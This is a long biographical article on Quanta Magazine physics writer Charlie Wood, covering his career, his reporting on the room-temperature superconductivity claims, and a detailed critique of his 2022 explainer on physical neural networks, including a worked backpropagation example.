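# Charlie Wood of Quanta Magazine: career in physics journalism and reporting on machine learning

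## Physics training, teaching and early reporting

Charlie Wood is an American science journalist who writes about physics for a general audience. His author page at Quanta Magazine lists him as a senior staff writer, and most of the articles on the page are about quantum theory, gravity, particles and astronomy. He sometimes explains neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), which learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers.

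Quanta is an online magazine about mathematics and basic science that the Simons Foundation, a private research funder in New York, launched in 2012. According to *About Quanta*, the magazine's staff decide what to cover, and nobody outside the news team, including the foundation, reviews articles before publication.

### Education and teaching

Nearly everything public about Wood's life before Quanta comes from the short profiles that outlets print on an author's page or under an article. Authors usually write these themselves, and the wording suggests that Wood did, since five outlets describe him as covering physics or the physical sciences "both on and off the planet". Scienceline, Live Science and Nautilus all say he has an undergraduate degree in physics from Brown University, in Rhode Island, but all three are probably repeating Wood's own statement. There is no particular reason to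 doubt it, since an employer can easily check a degree.

The fullest profile of Wood is from The Christian Science Monitor, a Boston newspaper where he worked in 2017. According to the profile, which also lists his Brown degree, he comes from Maine and taught abroad before turning to journalism. He taught physics in rural Mozambique with the Peace Corps, the US government agency that sends volunteers abroad. In Japan he taught English with the JET program, through which the Japanese government brings in foreign graduates, mostly as assistant language teachers in schools.

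According to later profiles at Scienceline, Live Science and Nautilus, Wood taught "physics and English in Mozambique and Japan", which could mean he taught both subjects in both places. The Monitor's version is a better guide because it is more specific and fits what JET mainly recruits people to do. On Bluesky, Wood describes himself as "exJET" and "R(ecovering)PCV", a joke on the abbreviation for a returned Peace Corps volunteer. These descriptions support his participation in both programs but don't show what he taught in each.

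These notes don't give years for the degree or either teaching job, and their order is a guess based on the order in which the notes mention them. Peace Corps service normally lasts about two years and a JET contract one, with the option to renew, so Wood probably taught for three years or more if he completed both terms. He doesn't explain in the profiles why he left teaching for journalism. The closest he comes is the remark on his Monitor page that he is passionate about "all things science and language".

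### The Christian Science Monitor, 2017

Wood's earliest dated job on record was at the Monitor, whose own page lists him on the Rapid Response team from January through April 2017 and on the science desk that summer. Four of the five stories on that page are about physics or space, covering quarks, a solar eclipse, space junk, and physics teaching in New Jersey. The fifth is about robots.

*Robot communication*, published in The Christian Science Monitor on August 2, 2017, is the earliest piece in which Wood touches on AI. The article starts with the problem that people needed to know what robots were about to do as the machines moved from factory cages into hospitals and shopping malls. Wood organizes the material by who is signaling to whom, beginning with robots that show their state to people. Daniel Brooks, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, had found in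 a survey that traffic-light colors overlaid with a simple symbol were enough to tell untrained bystanders how a robot was doing.

Wood then turns to the reverse problem of robots that interpret people. Julie Shah's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had trained a program to predict where someone was going to reach, with 75 percent accuracy, from a quarter or half second of arm movement. Her group had also built a system that learned from watching nurses and doctors and suggested decisions about patient care. Nurses in controlled experiments accepted 90 percent of its suggestions. Wood gives no comparison for that figure, so readers cannot tell how often the same nurses would have accepted a colleague's advice, or whether following the system's suggestions would have helped patients.

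The last robot in the story responds to a single electrical brain signal, which occurs when a person notices a mistake. A volunteer in an electrode cap watched the robot sort paint cans and spools of wire into two buckets. The robot guessed at random and corrected itself when the cap detected the signal. It was right about 85 percent of the time, which Wood judged too low for a factory floor. Wood focuses on what people and robots can perceive of each other. The term "machine learning" appears only twice in the article, once in a quotation from Shah, and he does not define it.

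### New York University and Scienceline

Wood next joined the Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program (SHERP), a master's course for science journalists at New York University (NYU). NYU's *Awards* confirms this, listing him as "SHERP 2018" in an item on a National Magazine Award that he shared in 2025. His Bluesky profile includes "SHERP36", for the program's 36th class. The 41st class graduated in December 2023, according to NYU, so the 36th would have graduated in December 2018. The course takes 16 months, according to NYU's *Science, Health & Environmental Reporting*. If it was the same length then, Wood started in about September 2017, within weeks of his summer at the Monitor.

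SHERP students learn largely by publishing in professional outlets and in the program's own magazine, Scienceline, and each completes at least one internship. Wood's Scienceline archive has twelve pieces, dated from November 2017 to October 2018, on subjects including electroshock therapy, climate records in Mongolian tree rings, the fuel budget of the Cassini probe at Saturn, a community garden in New York and robots for experiments on zebrafish.

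The piece closest to his later work is Scienceline's *Does a theory of everything exist?* (2018), an essay about what theoretical physicists should do when a principle that has guided them for decades stops working. Wood opens on a flight between New York and Tokyo, remarking that almost nothing about it would surprise a 19th-century scientist. He then describes matter at smaller and smaller scales, from atoms to the electrons, protons and neutrons inside them, and then to the three quarks in each proton or neutron. The Standard Model is the theory of these smallest known particles and their interactions, and physicists confirmed its last missing particle in 2012. Many of them expected to discover supersymmetry next, a proposed balance in nature that would require a new class of particles. But in nearly ten years, physicists had not found the most likely of these particles at the Large Hadron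 Collider, the giant accelerator at CERN near Geneva.

To explain why so many people had expected supersymmetry, Wood divides physicists' reasons for wanting a deeper theory into two lists. The "bucket list" contains observations that any complete theory must explain, such as the pull of unseen matter on galaxies. The "wish list" contains features of the current theory that merely look ugly or too coincidental, such as the low mass of the Higgs boson, the particle that gives others their mass. The wish list had a good record. In the 1940s and 1950s physicists disliked the growing number of supposedly elementary particles, and many of those particles turned out to consist of quarks. Supersymmetry also came largely from the wish list, and the essay's question is a real one because supersymmetry has not been found.

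Wood's interviewees disagree about it. Chris Polly, of the Fermilab laboratory in Illinois, points out that the moon happens to be the right size to cover the sun, and that nobody needs a theory to explain this. Gian Giudice, head of theory at CERN, compares present-day physicists to a biologist who tries to understand zebras by counting stripes. The pattern will look arbitrary until she learns about lions and evolution. Giudice suggests that physicists have studied each scale of nature separately, and that the remaining puzzles may involve several scales at once.

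Experimenters, meanwhile, were looking for flaws in the Standard Model. One possible flaw involved the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. A 2001 measurement of the muon had differed from the theory's prediction by less than three ten-thousandths of a percent. Wood wrote that this could be a sign of new particles or statistical bad luck. In May 2025 he reported on Bluesky that theorists had revised the prediction and the anomaly was gone. The essay is unusual among these early pieces because Wood writes in the first person and ends with his own opinion, that nature follows a single set of rules. Wood says the physicists he asked about a final level of reality at first politely declined to speculate.

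His earliest known article for Quanta appeared nine days later, on August 22, 2018. NYU's *Story Gallery* credits it to him as a member of the class of 2018, and if the estimate above is right, he was still a student. The article, *Black Hole Firewalls Could Be Too Tepid to Burn*, covers a dispute over what would happen to an astronaut, Alice, who fell into a black hole. In Einstein's theory, she would notice nothing special at the event horizon, the boundary past which there is no return. In 2012, four physicists argued that if information can never be destroyed, as quantum mechanics requires, the horizon must be a wall of intensely hot material.

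Samir Mathur of Ohio State University had a third picture, in which the black hole is a ball of strings, the tiny objects that replace particles in string theory. Wood explains that a particle that gains energy can only speed up, while a string can also stretch and swell, so enough strings packed together form a ball as large as the black hole they replace. The surface of this "fuzzball" is hot, but it expands to take in whatever is falling toward it. Mathur's team calculated that for a fuzzball with the mass of the sun, the chance of one of Alice's particles hitting outgoing radiation on the way down was close to zero. She would reach the surface more or less unburned, although gravity would have stretched her, probably fatally.

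Wood then spends several paragraphs on reasons for caution. No experimental evidence supports string theory. Marika Taylor, a string theorist at the University of Southampton, told him that Mathur's calculations generalize from simplified models. Donald Marolf, one of the four physicists behind the firewall argument, wanted to know how the team had handled forces other than gravity.

### Popular Science and other magazines

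By the autumn of 2018 Wood was also writing for Popular Science, and he later wrote for Live Science, Space.com and Scientific American. His author profiles name these outlets but do not establish the order in which he wrote for them, because editors sometimes update an author note after the article is published. Nautilus' reprint of the black hole story, *Black Hole Firewalls Could Be Too Tepid to Burn*, has a note that mentions Scientific American and Live Science, neither of which is in his Scienceline profile. The same note appears on his Nautilus author page, so it may well be newer than the reprint. The terms of his work are also unclear. On Bluesky, Wood writes "formerly" before both Popular Science and the Monitor, which may mean he had a steadier role than freelancing, perhaps one of the internships that SHERP requires.

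About half of the 21 oldest stories on Wood's Popular Science list are on physics or space. The rest cover subjects as varied as drunk birds in Minnesota, a termite landfill the size of Great Britain, beatboxing in an MRI scanner and Maine's voting system. Together with the five stories on his Monitor page and the twelve at Scienceline, that makes 38 early pieces. Going by their headlines and summaries, only two, including the Monitor's robot story, are plainly about machines that learn.

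The other is Popular Science's *Thought-reading AI helps a person with quadriplegia play Guitar Hero*. The list places it just before his report on that year's Nobel Prize in physics, so it dates from about September 2018. It is about Ian Burkhart, who lost the use of his arms below the elbow in a diving accident. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the part of his brain that controls his right hand. A computer interpreted the signals, and a sleeve on his forearm stimulated the muscles with electric current. Brain activity drifts from day to day with sleep, medication and coffee, so the program had to keep relearning Burkhart's signals, which took hours.

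This time Wood defines a neural network as a program that separates similar-looking data by "guessing and checking a bunch of different rules". As a first definition, this conveys the trial and error, but it leaves out how one guess leads to the next. Training makes each new guess by slightly adjusting the network's numbers in the direction that reduces the error.

He explains the two kinds of learning in the story more exactly. In supervised learning, Burkhart thought about a named movement on cue, and the network matched the signal to the name. A second network then took over while he used the device freely. It had no labels for his intended movements, so it guessed them from what the first stage had learned and retrained itself on those guesses. Wood compares this to taking one Spanish course and then keeping the language up by watching Mexican soap operas, which is slower than having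 a teacher but may be enough to stop the decline. The comparison is good because the student starts with some Spanish, just as the method depends on earlier training. The combined system identified Burkhart's intended movements correctly more than 90 percent of the time for a year without a new training session. It also learned a new movement, opening the hand, to nearly 90 percent accuracy from seven minutes of his input.

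Wood returned to black holes in *Black Hole Factories May Hide at Cores of Giant Galaxies*, an article for Scientific American. Judging by its identifier, it appeared in a February 2020 issue, though the online text includes later results. Since 2015 the LIGO observatory had been detecting gravitational waves, ripples in space-time, from colliding black holes, and many of these were heavier than astronomers had expected. Wood describes one proposed explanation step by step. Some galaxies have a disk of hot gas around a giant central black hole. Smaller black holes cross the disk, and friction tips their orbits into it. Uneven pressures gather them into rings, where they pair off. The gas then makes each pair collide about 1,000 times sooner than it would in empty space, and the resulting black hole can merge again.

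He then gives two ways to test the idea. Black holes formed by earlier mergers should spin at around 70 percent of the theoretical maximum, and some should exceed about 50 solar masses, the limit many theorists expect for black holes made from single stars. Two early candidates fitted loosely, but the researchers concluded that ordinary pairs could explain them just as well. A collision in May 2019 fitted much better because its black holes had 66 and 85 solar masses and both spun at about the predicted rate. Maya Fishbach, a LIGO member who was not involved in the research, told Wood that nobody in the field would want to pick a side yet, since the data could prove them wrong within a year.

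## Physics reporting at Quanta Magazine

Two weeks after the black hole article, Quanta published Wood's piece on quaternions, a 19th-century number system for describing rotations. His report on the first animal genus that biologists had defined by its genes alone followed six days later. His author page, Quanta Magazine's *Charlie Wood*, lists no further articles until April 29, 2019, when he wrote about whether dark matter could be causing a strange glow at the center of the Milky Way. He has written for the magazine regularly since then, with eight articles in 2019, about 16 in 2020 and at least eight each year after that.

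It isn't clear when Wood moved from freelance work to Quanta's staff. An undated Space.com profile, *Charlie Wood*, describes him as a freelance journalist who contributes to Quanta and other publications, so it must date from after August 2018. He had joined the staff by June 2022, when a reader's note copied his byline with the title "Staff Writer". The jump in output in 2020 might mark the change, but a busy freelancer could also have written 16 articles in a year.

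Wood's title of senior staff writer is probably recent. Quanta called him a staff writer in April 2025, and he still described himself as "Physics staff writer" on Bluesky in a copy of his profile with posts up to that November. His Quanta author page doesn't show when the title changed, because it prints "Senior Staff Writer" above all his articles, including those from September 2018.

### The range of the beat

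The list has 107 articles from September 2018 to November 2026, not counting the landing page of a special issue. The black hole article of August 2018 brings the known total to 108. The entries do not name co-authors, so some of the articles may be joint work.

Nearly all of Wood's reporting for Quanta Magazine is about physics or subjects close to it, apart from his coverage of the animal genus and a 2019 report on how plants protect their offspring from mutations. In April 2022 he reported on a measurement that put the mass of the W boson, one of the particles behind radioactive decay, above what the Standard Model allows. In April 2026 he covered experiments that had nearly ruled out the sterile neutrino, a hypothetical particle that physicists had proposed to explain decades of odd results. He also writes about methods, as in a 2021 article on Stefano Laporta, a little-known physicist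 whose algorithm has become standard for difficult particle calculations.

His astronomy and cosmology articles often begin with a new instrument or a larger set of data. *The New History of the Milky Way* (2020) is about the Gaia spacecraft, whose 2018 data covered the motions of roughly a billion stars, compared with thousands in earlier surveys. Astronomers used the data to find traces of ancient collisions and parts of the galaxy's disk that looked far too old. In April 2024 Wood reported that a map of the cosmos had given a hint that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, might be weakening. He returned to the subject eleven months later, when the map had grown and the evidence was stronger.

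Wood returns most often to quantum gravity, the attempt to describe gravity with quantum theory. Many of his articles on the subject involve holography, the idea that a space with gravity can be equivalent to a quantum system with one dimension fewer. He wrote about holography in November 2019, in connection with Stephen Hawking's analysis of black holes. In June 2026 he covered research that traces the flexibility of space-time to "magic", physicists' name for one measure of how quantum a system is. Quanta published another long article on holography that September.

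Wood also covers quantum computers. His 2023 article *Physicists Create Elusive Particles That Remember Their Pasts* is about two experiments that used quantum processors to produce particles that can exist only in two dimensions. Moving these particles around one another, or "braiding" them, leaves a lasting record of their paths, which a computer could use to store information with some protection against errors. In April 2026 he reported that two groups had greatly reduced the size of the quantum computer needed to crack common online security.

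In 2026 he also wrote about lightning, electrons that flow like water, a new theory of fluids, and the "little red dots" that the James Webb Space Telescope keeps finding. The latest article, from November 6, is about a theorem that undermines Einstein's defense of an everyday notion of reality.

### How much of it is about machine learning

Going by titles and summaries, six of the 107 articles are about machine learning. Four came out between January and May 2022 and cover a network that infers the contents of a universe from one galaxy, the behavior of electrons in molecules, programs that search data for equations, and neural networks made from physical objects. The other two are about string theory (April 2024) and the equations of fluid flow (January 2026). A February 2026 article about clouds in climate models is a borderline case because its summary mentions computer scientists but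 not AI.

Six in 107 is about one in 18, nearly the same share as in his early work (two of 38), so the count is no evidence that Wood has been moving toward AI. If anything, his range has narrowed since he wrote about drunk birds and voting systems.

Four of the ten articles Wood published between January and May 2022 were on machine learning. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November, so the chatbot boom can't have drawn him to the subject. The release set off a rush of AI coverage, but none of the 29 articles he published after those ten, up to early April 2024, were on machine learning.

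The list doesn't show what drew Wood to machine learning. He may have proposed the articles, an editor may have assigned them, or physicists may have been doing more with machine learning by then. The last seems most likely, since all six articles relate to physics or mathematics. Quanta also had another writer for AI in general. Eight days before the first of the 2022 articles, Mariam Ahmed of the trade site Talking Biz News reported in *Quanta Magazine appoints Rorvig staff writer* (2022) that Mordechai Rorvig had joined to cover computer science, including AI.

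Quanta's larger AI projects continued to go to other writers. In 2025 the magazine released a special series on how AI is changing science, but no article on Wood's list comes from it. He covered the Nobel Prize in physics in 2022 and 2023, but the list has no report on the 2024 prize, which went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. The list also does not include *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*, an April 2025 Quanta article that traces modern AI to the physics of complex materials.

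Wood had written about a related subject in June 2019, when he covered the theory that the brain's network of neurons sits at a tipping point between two phases, roughly as a material can sit on the boundary between two states. In one phase a burst of activity soon dies out, and in the other it spreads without limit. The new experiments he reported supported the theory in some respects and raised problems for it in others.

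A year later, Wood wrote an article for Quanta Magazine on the Ising model, which was then a century old. The model is a drastically simplified picture of a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down, each tending to line up with its neighbors. Researchers also apply it to brains, replacing the arrows with neurons that fire or stay silent. Both articles, though not about AI, are about how many simple connected parts can together do something that none of them does alone, which is also the basic idea of a neural network.

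### Two claims of room-temperature superconductivity

In October 2020 Wood wrote "Room-Temperature Superconductivity Achieved for the First Time", about what looked like one of the biggest physics results of the year. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and all previously known ones had needed cold, usually extreme cold. Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his team reported in Nature that a compound of hydrogen, carbon and sulfur superconducted at up to 59 degrees Fahrenheit (15 degrees Celsius), more than 50 Fahrenheit degrees above the previous record.

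Wood explains why researchers turned to hydrogen. In an ordinary wire, moving electrons bump into atoms, which causes resistance. In a superconductor, the electrons make the lattice of atoms vibrate, and the vibrations pull the electrons into pairs that flow freely. Heat breaks up the pairs. Hydrogen atoms are very light, so they vibrate faster and bind the pairs more tightly, but hydrogen turns into a metal only at enormous pressure. Mixing it with other elements lowers the pressure needed. Dias's team added methane to hydrogen sulfide, heated the mixture with a laser, and crushed it between two diamonds to about 75 percent of the pressure in Earth's core.

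Wood's cautions in the article were about the compound's usefulness. He wrote that it would never be used in power lines or trains, because it worked only under that pressure. He also reported that the team didn't know how the atoms were arranged, or even the exact formula. Eva Zurek, a theorist with loose ties to the lab, had predicted different behavior for one metal that might have formed. In hindsight these look like warnings, but Wood presented them as puzzles about a real discovery, and nobody he quoted doubted the data. Ion Errea, a theorist who was not involved in the work, called it "the first time we can really claim" such a result.

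Most other outlets were no more careful than Quanta. The website of Dias's lab at the University of Rochester lists equally confident headlines from New Scientist, Science News and MIT Technology Review. Chemistry World was right to use the word "claimed".

Doubts about the paper began soon after publication. Superconductors expel magnetic fields, and the team had subtracted a background signal from its measurements to show this in such a tiny sample. Outside researchers found the subtraction strange, and it didn't match the method described in the paper. Nature retracted the paper on September 26, 2022, over the objections of Dias and his co-authors. Quanta then changed the article's headline to *Room-Temperature Superconductivity Claim Falls Apart* and put a long note above Wood's original text.

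In Wood's 2020 report, Mikhail Eremets, whose lab had set earlier records, praised the use of carbon. In the note, he says his group spent half a year trying to repeat the result and found superconductivity only up to –73 degrees Celsius. The Nautilus reprint, *Room-Temperature Superconductivity Achieved for the First Time* (2020), still has the old headline.

Less than six months after the retraction, Dias announced a second superconductor to an overflowing room at a physics meeting in Las Vegas. The material, made of lutetium, hydrogen and a little nitrogen, was supposed to superconduct at 21 degrees Celsius and about 1 gigapascal. That pressure is ten times the pressure at the bottom of the Mariana Trench, but less than a hundredth of what similar materials had needed.

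Quanta Magazine's *Room-Temperature Superconductor Discovery Meets With Resistance* appeared on March 8, 2023, the day Nature published the paper, and draws on ten independent experts. It first presents the evidence the team reported: a drop in resistance, a peak in a property related to how easily the material warms, and a direct measurement of the expelled magnetic field. James Hamlin, a physicist at the University of Florida, called the work "a tour de force" but wondered whether it had the same problems as the earlier research.

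About half of the article covers those problems. Jorge Hirsch of the University of California, San Diego, and Dirk van der Marel of the University of Geneva had examined the raw data that the team released for the first compound. They argued that someone had produced the "raw" data by working backward from the published numbers, when researchers should calculate the published numbers from the raw data. Hamlin had separately questioned the electrical measurements. Dias denied any wrongdoing and said that the reviewers had seen all the data this time. Although Eremets had failed to repeat the first result, he found it "difficult to imagine a second retraction".

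Dozens of labs could work at the lower pressure, so they should have been able to check the claim quickly. But Dias refused to share samples, citing his intellectual property. He also told Quanta that his startup had raised more than $20 million from investors including the chief executives of Spotify and OpenAI. After publication, his representative told the magazine that the company had not raised the money and that the investors he named were only prospective. Quanta added this to the article, along with a quotation from a 2021 talk in which Dias said the company already had the money.

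In September 2023, eight of the paper's 11 authors, not including Dias, asked Nature to withdraw it, and the journal did so on November 7. According to Conover and Riordon (2023) of Science News, the eight said that the paper "does not accurately reflect the provenance of the investigated materials", among other faults.

The 2023 article holds up much better than the one from 2020. Wood had a retraction to work from, but he also examined what other labs would need to test the result and included people who flatly disbelieved it. Two weeks later, he reported on a challenge to another celebrated claim, that physicists had sent quantum information through a simulated wormhole in a quantum computer. His list of articles does not include one on the original announcement.

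### The award for "The Unraveling of Space-Time"

On September 25, 2024, Quanta published a special issue on space-time, the four-dimensional combination of space and time in Einstein's theory. Many physicists now suspect that space-time arises from something more fundamental. The issue won the 2025 National Magazine Award for Best Single-Topic Issue, which the American Society of Magazine Editors (ASME) presented on April 10, 2025. Quanta dates the award to 2024 on its "About" page, probably because the issue came out that year.

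The 2025 National Magazine Award for Best Single-Topic Issue went to Quanta as a whole. The other finalists were National Geographic, The New York Times Magazine, The Verge and Long Lead. ASME's *Single-Topic Issue* names the editor in chief, Samir Patel, and the issue's editors, Natalie Wolchover and Michael Moyer, but none of the writers. The issue had nine pieces, according to Quanta Magazine's *Quanta Wins 2025 National Magazine Award for Best Single-Topic Issue* (2025), and NYU Journalism's *Charlie Wood (SHERP 2018) shares National Magazine Award* (2025) credits Wood with five.

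One of the five pieces, *The Thought Experiments That Fray the Fabric of Space-Time*, describes three imagined situations that lead physicists to doubt that space-time is fundamental. The other four follow different attempts to find out what might underlie space-time. Wood writes about dualities, in which two very different descriptions fit the same physics; mathematics from the 1930s that may help explain how a holographic space-time holds together; and geometric shapes that encode how particles behave without reference to space or time. The last piece is an interview with the physicist Latham Boyle, who thinks space-time may remain part of the next theory.

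## How Wood explains neural networks

Wood explains neural networks most fully in *How to Make the Universe Think for Us*, published in Quanta Magazine on May 31, 2022. The article is about physical neural networks, in which a material object such as a metal plate or a circuit does the work of a computer program. Wood first explains ordinary neural networks, using the example of a program that reads a handwritten 4.

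The network is a grid of "neurons" in layers, and each neuron stores a number. The first layer holds the image, perhaps with one neuron for the shade of each pixel. Lines connect the neurons in neighboring layers, and each line has a weight, a number that starts out random. The network multiplies the values in one layer by the weights to fill in the next. The neuron with the highest value in the last layer gives the answer, so if that is the second neuron, the answer is 2.

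An algorithm called backpropagation trains the network. It compares the last layer with the correct result, which here is a high value in the fourth neuron and low values in the others, then steps back through the layers and calculates how to change each weight. Wood's account is much better than his 2018 definition of a network as something that guesses and checks rules, because it explains how one guess leads to the next. The method would be easier to follow with numbers, but he gives none.

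### One training step

Take a single output neuron with two inputs, 1 and 0.5, and weights of 0.2 and 0.4. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, a step Wood leaves out:

output = (1 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4

Suppose the correct output is 1. The loss measures how wrong the network is. It is often half the squared error, which here is ½ × (0.4 − 1)² = 0.18. The algorithm then calculates how the loss changes with each weight. For this kind of loss, that slope is the error times the input, so it is −0.6 × 1 = −0.6 for the first weight and −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight will reduce the loss.

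The learning rate sets the size of the step. With a rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.06 to 0.26 and the second by 0.03 to 0.43. The output is now 0.26 + 0.215 = 0.475, closer to 1, and the loss has fallen to about 0.14. The first weight moved twice as far because its input was twice as large.

When a network has more layers, backpropagation works backward through them. If the input of 0.5 came from an earlier neuron, the algorithm also calculates the slope of the loss with respect to that input, which is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. It then uses −0.24 to calculate the slopes for the earlier layer's weights, just as it used −0.6 for these weights. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight in the network, while testing the weights individually would take a separate run for each.

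Wood also leaves out the nonlinear function. A neuron normally adds up its inputs and passes the total through a function whose graph isn't a straight line, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without this function, extra layers add nothing, because any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single layer, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. In *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning*, Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra (2026) tested this on points that form two concentric circles. A linear network put 61 percent of the points in the right circle, and a conventional neural network put 99 percent.

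Most readers of a magazine article don't need this detail, but it matters more in this one. Some of the physical systems Wood describes are nonlinear and some are not, and that difference explains a good deal about their results.

### A plate, a crystal and a circuit

Wood opens in Peter McMahon's laboratory at Cornell University, where "one of the world's worst neural networks" classifies an image of a 6 as a zero. The device is a titanium plate bolted to a speaker, with a microphone pointed at it. The speaker plays the image as sound, the plate's vibrations mix the sound, and the microphone records the result. If the recording is loudest in the sixth millisecond, for instance, the answer is 6. McMahon compares the approach to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers measure the airflow around a wing without hours of supercomputer simulation.

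His group trained three such systems to read handwritten digits. Wood gives their accuracy as 87 percent for the plate, 93 percent for an electronic circuit and 97 percent for a laser shining through a crystal. *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2022) reports the same figures, but the three systems differ more than Wood's list suggests.

The plate's 87 percent is close to what a simple linear classifier achieves on a computer. When the researchers removed the plate's effect from the calculation to check that it was contributing, accuracy dropped to 10 percent, the same as guessing. The circuit beat the plate because it contains a transistor, which makes it nonlinear, according to the preprint *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* by Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021). The circuit's 93 percent also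 comes from averaging the predictions of seven separate networks.

The laser system was a hybrid. The image first went through trained digital layers, which could reach roughly 90 percent accuracy by themselves, so the light added about seven percentage points. Wood doesn't mention this, which is the most serious gap in his account of the experiments. A reader would assume that the crystal classified the image by itself, as the plate very nearly did.

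Wood makes clear that the main weakness of these systems is that training them "requires a return to the digital world". Backpropagation runs a network in reverse, and a plate can't easily unmix a sound, so the group built a digital model of each system and ran the backward pass on that. Wood doesn't mention that the real object still did every forward pass. The plate or crystal processed the image, a computer measured the error, and the digital model then estimated how to change the weights.

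When Wright and colleagues used only a digital model of the laser system to train it to recognize spoken vowels, the real device never got above about 40 percent accuracy. It reached 93 percent when they included the real device in the training.

McMahon told Wood that "any physical system can be a neural network". In its paper, however, his group cautioned that some systems may suit only a restricted class of calculations, and that any savings come after training, since training needs a computer. The researchers expected their devices to assist conventional hardware rather than replace it.

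### Arrows and springs

The rest of the article is about systems that might also do the learning. Florian Marquardt of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light proposed a machine that actually runs backward, and he had simulated one that used light. Wood says this requirement limits the options. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (Bösch, Gediz and colleagues, 2026) has since set out conditions under which a system can produce its own training signal. In a linear system, it is enough that signals travel equally well in both directions between any two points, even if some energy leaks away. For a nonlinear system that changes over time, the method also needs a way to reverse the motion, which ordinary friction generally rules out.

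Equilibrium propagation avoids the problem because the system never has to run in reverse. Wood explains it with a grid of arrows joined by springs. The arrows are neurons and the springs are weights, and a tighter spring pulls its two arrows more strongly into line. You set the arrows on the left to match the image and hold them there. The others flip until the grid settles, and the arrows on the right give the answer. Then you attach more arrows that show the correct answer, let the grid settle again, and compare the two states to decide which springs to tighten.

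This is a good picture of a difficult idea, but it leaves out how gentle the second step has to be. In the original method, introduced in *Equilibrium Propagation* (Scellier and Bengio, 2016), neurons take a continuous range of values, and the correct answer only nudges the outputs. Each weight then changes according to how the nudge changes the product of the two values it connects. If two neurons settle at 0.50 and 0.40 before the nudge, and at 0.50 and 0.42 after it, the product rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so the spring between them should tighten slightly. Scellier and Bengio proved that as the nudge shrinks toward zero, these changes follow the slope of the error, which backpropagation also calculates. Wood says the two methods are equivalent without mentioning this condition. It is also hard to see in his picture because the arrows can only point to 0 or 1, and a very small nudge would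 usually flip none of them.

Wood misleadingly calls the method "unidirectional". The connections in Scellier and Bengio's network work equally in both directions, and the nudge at the output travels backward through the layers. He seems to mean that the network uses the same physical process, settling down, for both guessing and learning.

### The circuit that trains itself

Wood's last example is a circuit at the University of Pennsylvania that uses a similar method and adjusts its own weights. It learned to tell three kinds of flower apart with 95 percent accuracy. In *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (2021), Dillavou, Stern and colleagues report slightly over 95 percent accuracy on 120 irises, after training on 30 others. The inputs were the length and width of the petals and sepals, converted into voltages.

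The researchers built two copies of the circuit, each with 16 adjustable resistors. The first copy receives the flower's measurements and produces its own output voltages. The researchers then set the second copy's outputs part of the way from those voltages to the correct answer, a tenth of the way in the flower test, although Wood says the second copy "starts with the correct answer". If the first copy gives 2 volts and the target is 4, they hold the second at 2.2. Electronics at each pair of matching resistors compare the voltages across the two. If the voltage is larger in the second copy, both resistors go up one step out of 128, and otherwise both go down one. No central processor calculates the changes. The circuit could relearn one task after the researchers cut nearly a third of its connections.

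The flower result is weak evidence of learning. Dillavou and colleagues say in their paper that a simple linear classifier reaches 98 percent accuracy on the same flowers, and Wood could have told his readers this. The circuit is also linear, because ordinary resistors are linear. To turn its voltages into an answer, the researchers compared them with the average output for each species and chose the nearest. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra applied the same comparison directly to the flower measurements, without the circuit, and got 97 percent.

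Their figure is the best of 25 runs, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that irises were too easy a test. The resistors still adjusted themselves, which is the more basic result. The circuit also learned to produce specified voltages, a task that doesn't involve sorting anything by its nearest average.

### Brains, GPT-3 and the case for physics

Some of the article's strongest claims are Wood's own. He writes that digital learning "looks dramatically inefficient" beside the brain, and that on a child's diet of under 2,000 calories a day, GPT-3 would have needed a millennium to learn to chat. He gives no source for the comparison. That diet supplies about 850 kilowatt-hours a year, which implies roughly 850 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3. The comparison is striking but a bit unfair, since a trained network can be copied, while every child has to learn from scratch.

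The forecasts come from the scientists. McMahon says many physical systems can do some computations faster or more efficiently than a computer, and Sam Dillavou finds it "hard to believe" that nobody will build powerful computers on these principles. All six people Wood quotes work on such systems. He is frank about how poorly the devices perform but quotes nobody who doubts that the approach will succeed. That is unusual for Wood, whose first article for Quanta gave critics several paragraphs.

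Wood's remarks on GPT-3 are now dated. OpenAI released the model in 2020, and in May 2022 it was reasonable to call it groundbreaking and to say that the largest networks had more than half a trillion numbers to keep track of. Digital networks have improved greatly since then, so the standard that physical networks are trying to match has kept rising.

### Physical networks since 2022

Two years later, five of the six scientists Wood quotes co-wrote a review, *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024). It described the field as a niche with small laboratory demonstrations and reported that no training method had yet matched backpropagation in scale and performance.

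The best recent results come mostly from simulations. McMahon's group has simulated networks of coupled oscillators and similar systems that recognize handwritten digits with up to 99.2 percent accuracy on the same test used for the plate. In *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks*, King, Saebo and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the improvement to modern training techniques. They also say that most physical networks so far have been substantially less accurate than digital ones.

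Equilibrium propagation has improved considerably as an algorithm. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used it to train a network on a standard collection of more than a million photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 13.23 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent for backpropagation. But they trained it on ordinary graphics processors, and they don't know whether hardware could run their version efficiently.

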